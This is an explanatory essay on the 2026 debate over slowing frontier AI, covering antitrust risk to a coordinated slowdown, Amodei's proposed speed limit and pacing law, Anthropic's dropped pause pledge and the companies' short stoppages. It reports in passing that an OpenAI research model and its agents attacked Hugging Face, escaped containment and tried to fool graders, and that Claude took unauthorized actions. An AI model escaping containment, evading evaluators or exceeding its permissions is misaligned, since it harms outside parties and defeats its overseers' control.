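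That is somewhat unfair to the essay, which calls for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and does not treat voluntary promises as sufficient. Karpf's point about incentives is still strong, because until a government acts, each company decides how much to slow down and can change its mind. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". In the autumn of 2026, the practical alternative to the companies' own checks was often no checks at all, so those checks are worth having as long as people don't mistake them for regulation.

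### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law makes it difficult for companies to coordinate, even if they all want to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a deal between competitors to raise prices. An agreement to improve products more slowly can hurt customers in much the same way, because they pay the same subscription for a worse model than they would have had if the companies had competed.

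Good intentions are not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, saying that low bids would endanger public safety. A company can slow down by itself, or let in evaluators, without making an agreement with a competitor, so the legal problem arises mainly in Amodei's second step.

Amodei acknowledged this, writing that the government did not have to take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it began.

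On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains how the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* uses these statements. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they knew coordination was legally risky, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Fortune reports that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an exemption. Like Karpf, they object to private companies settling the matter among themselves.

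The plaintiffs allege that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public, and their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. This may be its weakness, because executives who all say that AI should slow down have not yet agreed on how much or from when, and the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses to show such an agreement. It could be more useful to them that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The case looks weak if the companies were discussing how to contain dangerous agents, but a discussion of when to release new models would be much more serious.

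The lawsuit was still at an early stage on 3 October, when Levine (2026) updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The court had not yet decided whether the four plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other subscribers as a class.

The waiver had little support in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies still approached Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" means building barriers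 against competitors, which a broad exemption would make easier.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint work than the debate suggests. Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would sue. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse because the companies could hold safety talks without one.

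However, sharing a method for containing agents is much easier to defend than agreeing that nobody will train a better model before spring, and pacing eventually requires something like such an agreement. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, because no company would have to make a deal with a competitor. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation.

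## Legal limits on speed: the plan of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, is the essay closest in date to the reported Veja article. In it, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlined a law that would slow AI development.

### Are the reasons against a pause good ones?

Amodei's stated reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe differently.

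These are mainly reasons to think a pause is undesirable. Only the one about authoritarian states also suggests that a pause is infeasible, since China might refuse to join or might cheat. That is a strong argument against the United States pausing alone, but a weak one against a pause that China joins and everyone can check, which is the kind Favaro and Clark had in mind in June. A week after the essay, Amodei said he would back a verifiable global freeze that included China. AI's benefits would be just as great under such a freeze, and safe AI just as possible, so the fear of falling behind seems to be the main objection.

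The benefits of AI are a reason to keep a pause short. In September, Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. A pause would put some future patients in the same position. How many depends partly on what else delays new drugs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei wrote that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulators, and warned that AI would overload the system unless governments reformed it. If promising drugs are already waiting for approval, finding the next ones a few months later does less harm. Scientists could also keep using existing models during a pause. Slowing down would still delay the benefits, and Amodei is willing to accept that delay.

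Supporters of a pause can agree that safe AI is possible but doubt that people will know how to build it by the time companies train the next few generations of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. That's fair, but "we would stop" is a firmer commitment than anything in the June statement, because it is a promise and applies regardless of what rivals do. However, it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Amodei named no evidence that would change their minds.

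Another argument against pausing, from Leicht (2026) in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing would let governments speed AI up or slow it down as circumstances change. The argument against pausing is strongest when one country stops alone, because a pause that everyone joins need not leave anyone in a worse position. Twelve days before Amodei's essay, Leicht also complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, so opponents would attack things its supporters didn't want and supporters would promise benefits that might never come.

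### Five principles for a law

Amodei's outline partly addresses that complaint, because the law he proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table follows the summaries by Parekh and by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

| Principle | What the company would have to do | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
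| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Receive sensitive details of incidents, unless they go to independent evaluators |
| Testing and auditing | Submit its models to tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | Run the tests or license others to run them, and block a release or an internal training run |
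| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Require this access by law, much as it does for bank examiners |
| Speed limit | Wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one | Enforce the wait |
| Pacing | Make its models safer and more secure as they become more capable | Have a qualified agency block training or deployment at set levels of capability |

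The rules apply well before a model goes on sale, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and it can misbehave inside the company, as OpenAI's research model did in July.

Amodei had asked for less in June, when he proposed modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory tests and a government power to block or deter the *deployment* of dangerous models. Automated AI research was one of the four risks to test for, but he proposed no limit on its speed and no government power over training. He thought governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Less than six months later, he wanted the government to be able to stop a training run.

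Parekh thought that the testing and pacing rules together came close to a licence to train, and that this was the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that got the least attention. He seems to be right. If an agency decided that no American frontier company's safeguards had kept up, it could impose the kind of national pause that Amodei rejects as a policy, even if no disaster was imminent.

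A government could also abuse this power, for example by holding up a company whose politics it disliked while letting a friendlier rival continue. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions, and in June he asked for protection against political favouritism. Much would depend on details too specific for a list of principles, such as deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal.

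Parekh reports that in September Amodei considered two methods for the pacing rule. A law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that reach a certain capability without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers the second method, capability thresholds, because it rewards companies for making their models safer. A simple compute cap would hold careful and careless companies to the same pace.

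The drawback is that a model's capability and safety are much harder to measure than computing power. An agency would have to judge both, and the company could dispute either judgement. To block a training run in advance, the agency would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. A finished model may also try to fool its graders, as OpenAI's agents did.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would do

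The speed limit is the most original part of the plan, and Parekh knew of no other frontier company head who had proposed one. Amodei wants a waiting period before each new model starts work on its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that this would "prevent it from accelerating out of control".

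A company that takes four months to produce each generation of models produces three generations a year. If the law adds two full months to each generation, the company produces two a year, and if it adds three, about 1.7. In general, if a generation takes *g* months and the law adds *w* months, the company produces 12 / (*g* + *w*) generations a year.

| Time per generation without a wait | Generations a year without a wait | With two months added | With three months added |
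|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 week | 52 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

The faster a company's models improve themselves, the more the wait slows it down. Even if AI could do all the other work instantly, a company that had to wait 60 days for each generation of models could complete only about six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait. This would seriously hinder an intelligence explosion, although each generation could still be a large improvement.

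But the table counts the whole wait as extra time, and some of it would overlap with testing. The company might already spend the first six weeks after training on tests, before its researchers start using the new model. In that case, if the waiting period starts when training ends, a 60-day wait adds only 18 days and a 90-day wait adds 48. The company would then produce about 2.6 generations a year with the shorter wait, or 2.2 with the longer one.

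Its researchers would also keep working on the next model during the wait, with help from the old one. If the old model lets them work three-quarters as fast as the new one would, they lose about three weeks of progress when a wait adds three months, and they still produce 2.5 generations a year. With both kinds of overlap, they would produce about 2.7, so a 90-day wait would hardly slow them down.

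The overlap would matter less in the situation Amodei fears most, in which only the new model could do the research by itself. Researchers would then achieve comparatively little with the old model, so the wait would delay them by most of its length. A speed limit would therefore work better against runaway self-improvement than against the steadier acceleration METR found in 2026, which Amodei would have to slow with the pacing rule or a longer wait.

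Lawmakers would also need to define "significantly more capable". Otherwise a company could split a large improvement into several small ones, none big enough to trigger the wait. And lawmakers would have to decide which research the new model may do during the wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait, which lasts only 14 days, lets safety and security teams use the model straight away. That is sensible, but a better way to supervise a powerful model might also make it more capable, so evaluators would have to look at individual projects to see whether a company was cheating.

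Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to slowing down as well as to pausing. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American labs slowed to two-thirds of their present speed and Chinese labs worked at the Americans' present speed, a lead of that size would disappear in a year and a half to three years. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on export controls to help hold China back.

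Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. To the extent that this is true, the American lead would last longer than the calculation suggests.

### Existing rules and a ban on superintelligence

American rules on frontier AI have so far mostly required companies to report on themselves. Anthropic supported three such state laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei said in June that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed the worst of them. He said it seemed better to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, then write stricter laws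 based on what the public learned.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in 2025, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. It does not let the state stop a training run or make a company wait between models.

The federal government had done less to bind companies by the end of November. Amodei described an executive order from the Trump administration as moving "incrementally towards a greater role for government", and said that Anthropic's June proposal went further. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary, so a company could ignore its pledge to work with outside evaluators without breaking the law. Amodei's plan would require companies to work with such evaluators. Neither SB 53 nor the accord includes a speed limit like the one he proposed.

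A ban on superintelligence, like the one ControlAI wants, would be stricter than Amodei's pacing rule because it would stop companies at a fixed point no matter how good their safety work was. If nobody learns to make much more capable models safe, the two laws should have the same effect. They would differ most if safety research succeeded, or if an agency wrongly believed that it had.

A bill to ban superintelligence would also have to define something nobody has built, and stop companies far enough short of it that they don't build it by accident. Amodei's agency could judge one generation of models at a time, which is easier but gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

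In August, Lifland and colleagues had instead defined pacing as controlling *when* AI above a specified capability level is developed, in a country or internationally. A government that did this would decide roughly how much time safety researchers get. Under a speed limit, it would decide only the minimum wait between models, and when models become dangerous would still depend on how much each one improves. The group called its proposals tentative and suggested starting with American companies and extending the rules to other countries later.

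### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, again accused Amodei of wanting regulation to hold back competitors. He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the scheme "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

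Fixed costs do favour large companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with annual sales of $50 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in June, would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. But Amodei's rules would not apply to that start-up unless it came close to the frontier, and training a frontier model is already so expensive that compliance costs would rarely determine whether a company tried to train one.

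VandeHei and Allen instead reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and customize until few guardrails are left. This concern undermines Sacks's case for leaving small models alone, but it is also a problem for Amodei, whose plan would not cover most of them. If Congress later extended the rules to small models, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

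The rest of the plan does not look like an attempt to protect Anthropic. A company that wanted protection would ask for one federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect AI companies from liability. The speed limit could also hurt whichever company is ahead, because if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own wait does, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up.

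The best evidence for Sacks's position is Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn and would have overridden much state law. Amodei may have changed his mind since, or Anthropic may ask for more in private than its chief executive does in public. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that AI companies perhaps "just want regulation to cement their market position", but offered no evidence.

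AI companies could still capture the agency after a law passed. The agency would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate. If those companies could also choose and pay their licensed testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient. These risks are good reasons to design the agency carefully, even if everyone who proposed it was sincere.

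Sacks had offered an alternative in September. He argued that product liability should discipline AI companies, without a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought fears about AI were overblown, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic".

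Liability doesn't require officials to predict which model will be dangerous, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to prevent it. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent an accident just large enough to bankrupt it. Compensation would also be of little use if people had permanently lost control of AI. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz, who often criticizes him, agrees.

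### The reception in Washington

When the plan came out, Congress seemed unlikely to listen to AI executives. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on their warnings. By late October, Washington was losing patience with the executives, who were becoming a political liability, according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026). VandeHei and Allen noted that the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays had brought no new laws and no real enforcement.

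On 1 December the conservative magazine National Review published a short piece, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), with a summary that describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Other AI companies were more receptive. On the day of the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and OpenAI's founders proposed limits of their own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". All of them want some kind of limits or rules, but that does not mean they support Amodei's five principles. Parekh points out that OpenAI's proposal gives governments no role.

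The midterm elections may help, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. According to Parekh, Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. But Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, and if he vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act. At three generations a year, even two years of debate would mean six new generations of models before the speed limit began.

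State legislatures could act sooner. Amodei intends his principles for states and other countries too, and Parekh reports that he wants California and New York to strengthen their existing laws. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so a California limit on development speed would apply to two of the leading developers without a vote in Congress. It would probably be challenged in court, because Trump has already signed an order to curtail state AI laws.

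## Pausing alone: what Anthropic has promised and done

A unilateral pause is a pause by one company or country, regardless of what others do. Anthropic could start one without waiting for Congress, China or its competitors. In June, Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause would achieve little beyond changing which developer leads, and might let the least cautious developers catch up. But Anthropic has since stopped or postponed parts of its work, and so has OpenAI.

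### Should one company stop first?

Whether it makes sense to pause alone depends on how rivals would respond. Game theory has two simple versions of this problem. Suppose only two companies, A and B, can each pause or continue. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would most like to continue while the other pauses.

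| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had paused.

In an assurance game, each company would most like both to pause, but neither wants to pause alone.

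| Assurance game | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. If A puts that probability at *p*, then pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should pause if *p* is more than one half. But pausing alone may be much worse for A than the value of 0 used here. If it were worth −4, A would need to be more than 83 percent sure that B would pause too.

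Anthropic describes itself as a player in an assurance game, since it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would use their pause to get ahead. But Anthropic also described something that sounds like a prisoner's dilemma when it called the temptation to cheat in secret "enormous", since a company that kept going during a pause could take the lead.

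Verification would help in both games. If each company can see whether the other has stopped, and will resume if it hasn't, neither can gain much by letting the other pause alone. The companies must then either both pause or both continue, and in both tables they prefer that both pause.

Without verification or an agreement, the result of a unilateral pause depends on what B does when it sees A stop. In the assurance game, B stops too, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2, so A can safely go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B carries on and takes the lead. Anthropic's case against a unilateral pause therefore assumes that at least one serious rival would carry on. That is reasonable with several companies in at least two countries, but some of the rivals have suggested they would not.

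*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong responding to the June essay, notes that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have both said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too". The author imagines Anthropic halting capabilities work for three months, putting everything into safety research, letting outsiders check, and asking the other labs to join. The author expects this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and thinks Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might refuse but could not catch up much in three months.

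The author's best evidence is the stir Anthropic caused by withholding Mythos. In response, for example, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute. One commenter answered that Anthropic could use a unilateral pause only once and that it would very probably not lead to a global one. Another pointed out that Mythos posed a specific danger that outsiders could understand, and doubted that a pause over vague concerns would send the same signal, especially if Anthropic restarted without much progress.

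The complaint about vagueness was fair in June, but less so after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The length of the pause also matters. If a rival works at the same speed, the leader stays ahead as long as the pause is shorter than its lead. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would lose all of it in a three-month pause and half of it in six weeks. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is therefore strong for a year-long pause but fairly weak for one lasting a few weeks.

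### The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic once committed in writing to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could do catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy, which dates from September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. If Anthropic could not put them in place before its models reached the next level, it was supposed to pause.

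The pledge had an exception, however. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain how it grew. Originally, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. That condition is easy to meet in a close race, so the pledge was weaker than it looked. Anthropic said that it would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

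Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the company's commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned several stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. It previously started from a high standard for future models, which it could lower if competitors did not keep up, but it now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

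In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it does not regard as binding. It also promised to try to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if it could do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic's main reason, which it repeated in June, was that if it stopped to build safeguards and others did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

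Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund agree that many people got that impression, and add that Anthropic failed to correct it.

Some critics preferred Anthropic's openness about the change to its old promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but appreciated that it said so. Williams and Freund had already considered an actual pause unlikely, and thought it better to drop the commitment openly than to keep it and use the escape clause. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed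 others to act, while a report admitting that the risks are unacceptable would draw much less attention.

The revision mattered in November, when Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for progress accelerated by AI. At that threshold, the February policy commits the company only to pursue the relevant goals on its own non-binding list. The old policy would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and to do so earlier, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has a separate chapter of recommendations for the industry.

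Williams and Freund also argued that a company blaming a collective action problem for its weaker promises should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic had at least partly met that criticism by the end of November, when Amodei was asking for a law that could block training runs.

### What the companies actually stopped

*Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]* is a fictional account of a complete halt to Anthropic's training in late March 2026, followed by a stock market slump and emergency diplomacy. None of these events happened. The post is labeled as fiction in its title and first line, but it is written as a news report, with invented quotations from Amodei, Clark and Altman, so an excerpt could easily mislead someone.

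One commenter found the story unconvincing and thought that if Anthropic ever paused, it would be because "something specific scared them". The real stoppages that summer were far smaller, but they fit that description quite well.

| Company and date | What it stopped or postponed | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
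| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and their riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, longer for some of it | Unauthorized actions by Claude |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution |

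Anthropic disclosed its summer halt at the start of September. According to Axios, the company had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also stopped training unreleased models in the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most of the training had resumed by the announcement, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

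Nolan wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, which makes the halt sound broader than it was. The company used the time to harden its test environments and install software that blocks a running agent's attempts to escape. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Nolan reported that this move began in April, so it was not simply a response to the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

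OpenAI's September stoppage came closest to a unilateral pause, because it was the broadest of the four. But it was short, and OpenAI has described it as a response to a containment failure. Stopping to repair a fault is sensible, but a company would probably do it even if it had no interest in slowing AI down.

Roon, a popular pseudonymous AI commentator, said the summer's pauses might be a success for the employees' open letter, but wanted companies to stop *before* an incident next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's own announcement was partly in line with this, calling for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing as soon as possible.

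### The promise at the United Nations

In a video message to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow development as much as necessary to ensure each new model it released was truly safe. AFP, in a report carried by Estado de Minas, called this his first unilateral commitment to slow down and noted that the coordinated slowdown he had requested earlier that month had not happened.

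As AFP reported, the promise did not depend on rivals. But Anthropic had made a more specific promise in 2023, which named thresholds and covered training as well as release, and had dropped it seven months before the speech. At the UN, Amodei did not say how Anthropic would decide that a model was safe, and he promised safety only for models that it releases. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a promise worded like this would not have covered it.

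### The postponed training run

On 30 November, Anthropic announced more concrete steps. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

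VEJA covered this decision that day. The magazine's summary says that the company wants to spend longer testing safety and security parameters, but it leaves out much of the work, which also included repairs. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, had repaired more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and had built tightly restricted computing clusters, which make its models harder to steal.

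Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If all progress stopped for six weeks once a year, Anthropic would lose about 12 percent of a year's progress. It would take almost nine such delays to add up to one year, the low end of the extra "year or two" that Amodei wanted in September. However, if METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, six weeks would have held as much progress as about twelve weeks did a year earlier.

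The decision probably set Anthropic back less than that, because it postponed only pretraining. Anthropic did not say that it would stop improving its existing models or looking for better training methods, and its researchers may start pretraining in January with a better plan than they had in November. The decision therefore delays one important project but does not pause frontier development.

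Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price is weak evidence, and Anthropic was also in the news over a paper on how its models can break encryption. But the rise makes it harder to argue that announcing a short delay must lower a listed company's share price.

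Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before a model that "advances the frontier" can help improve later ones. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. At three generations of models a year, a 14-day wait would at most reduce the number to about 2.7. Lotz reports that Amodei called it a small first step.

### Should the leader do more?

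On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

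The signers included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. A signer can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings without wanting the company to stop, so the number of signatures doesn't measure support for a unilateral pause.

In the essay he published twelve days later, Amodei answered the charge of racing by describing what he calls the "Race to the Top". He wrote that Anthropic sets an example, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denied that the "Race to the Top" means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

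Mowshowitz liked this mechanism but not the strategy around it. He argued that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits in a footnote that a company can set an example without being in front, although with less influence. If so, Anthropic would keep some influence after losing the lead, which weakens the case for staying ahead almost regardless of the consequences.

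The Race to the Top is also hard to reconcile with the June argument. If rivals copy Anthropic's responsible behaviour, some of them should copy a pause, so stopping alone would do more than change which company leads. Amodei could reply that companies copy easy practices but not ones that require large sacrifices. That is plausible, but it would mean his method works least well for a pause, the practice that would slow the race most.

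Some of the pressure came from Anthropic's own employees. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back. This was a considerable concession, since withholding models from the public would not stop them from misbehaving inside the company. The delay Anthropic announced six days later gave the employees who wanted to stop a small part of what they wanted.

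In a thread that Willison quoted on 10 June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) proposed a step short of a pause, in which the lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would get access to it. "By definition", he wrote, the frontier would not advance, and no lab would gain a dangerous advantage in power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for its own frontier research while planning to sabotage others who tried to do the same. Howard does not want a slowdown himself and prefers to spread the ability to do such research as widely as possible, but he argued that a leading lab that does want one should accept this restriction.

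The frontier could still advance under the proposal. The leader could make progress with its own researchers and older models, and a rival using the best model could overtake it, at which point the restriction would apply to the rival instead. If Anthropic adopted the rule alone, it would also give its competitors a better research tool than it allowed itself, which is the danger it warned about in June.

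Anthropic does not appear to have answered Howard directly. Its 14-day wait applies half of his idea, since the company holds off on using a new frontier model to build a better one but does not have to give anyone else access. A longer wait would let Anthropic test its claim that others will follow a good example, and the company would give up fairly little. It could keep selling the model and using it for safety research, and could end the wait if a less careful rival began to catch up.

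## Pausing together: China, measurement and verification

In a coordinated pause, several developers in several countries begin pausing under the same conditions. The developers who matter must take part, agree on a measure for the limit, and be able to check each other's compliance. By early December 2026, Amodei had said more clearly who would have to take part, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing in public about the measure, while verification had progressed the least.

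### Amodei's condition

The remarks that newspapers reported on 7 December came from a post on X, not an interview. Amodei published it late on the previous evening, a Sunday, according to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes it at length. Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it". He called the chances "very low", without giving a number, and thought it especially unlikely that such a pause would last, but wrote that "we should try".

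The June essay asked for labs in "multiple countries" but did not name China. Pigman added the mention of China. In December, Amodei made China's participation an explicit condition.

Less than a week earlier, Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements nearly agree on feasibility, since a plan with a very low chance of success is infeasible for most purposes. They conflict on desirability, because the November sentence makes no exception for a global pause. Perhaps he was thinking in November of pauses that China would ignore. His other objections would apply to a global pause too, so he must think the extra time it would give researchers outweighs them. Reuters reports that he expected at least an extra year or two for safety and alignment, which is also what he had hoped to gain from pacing.

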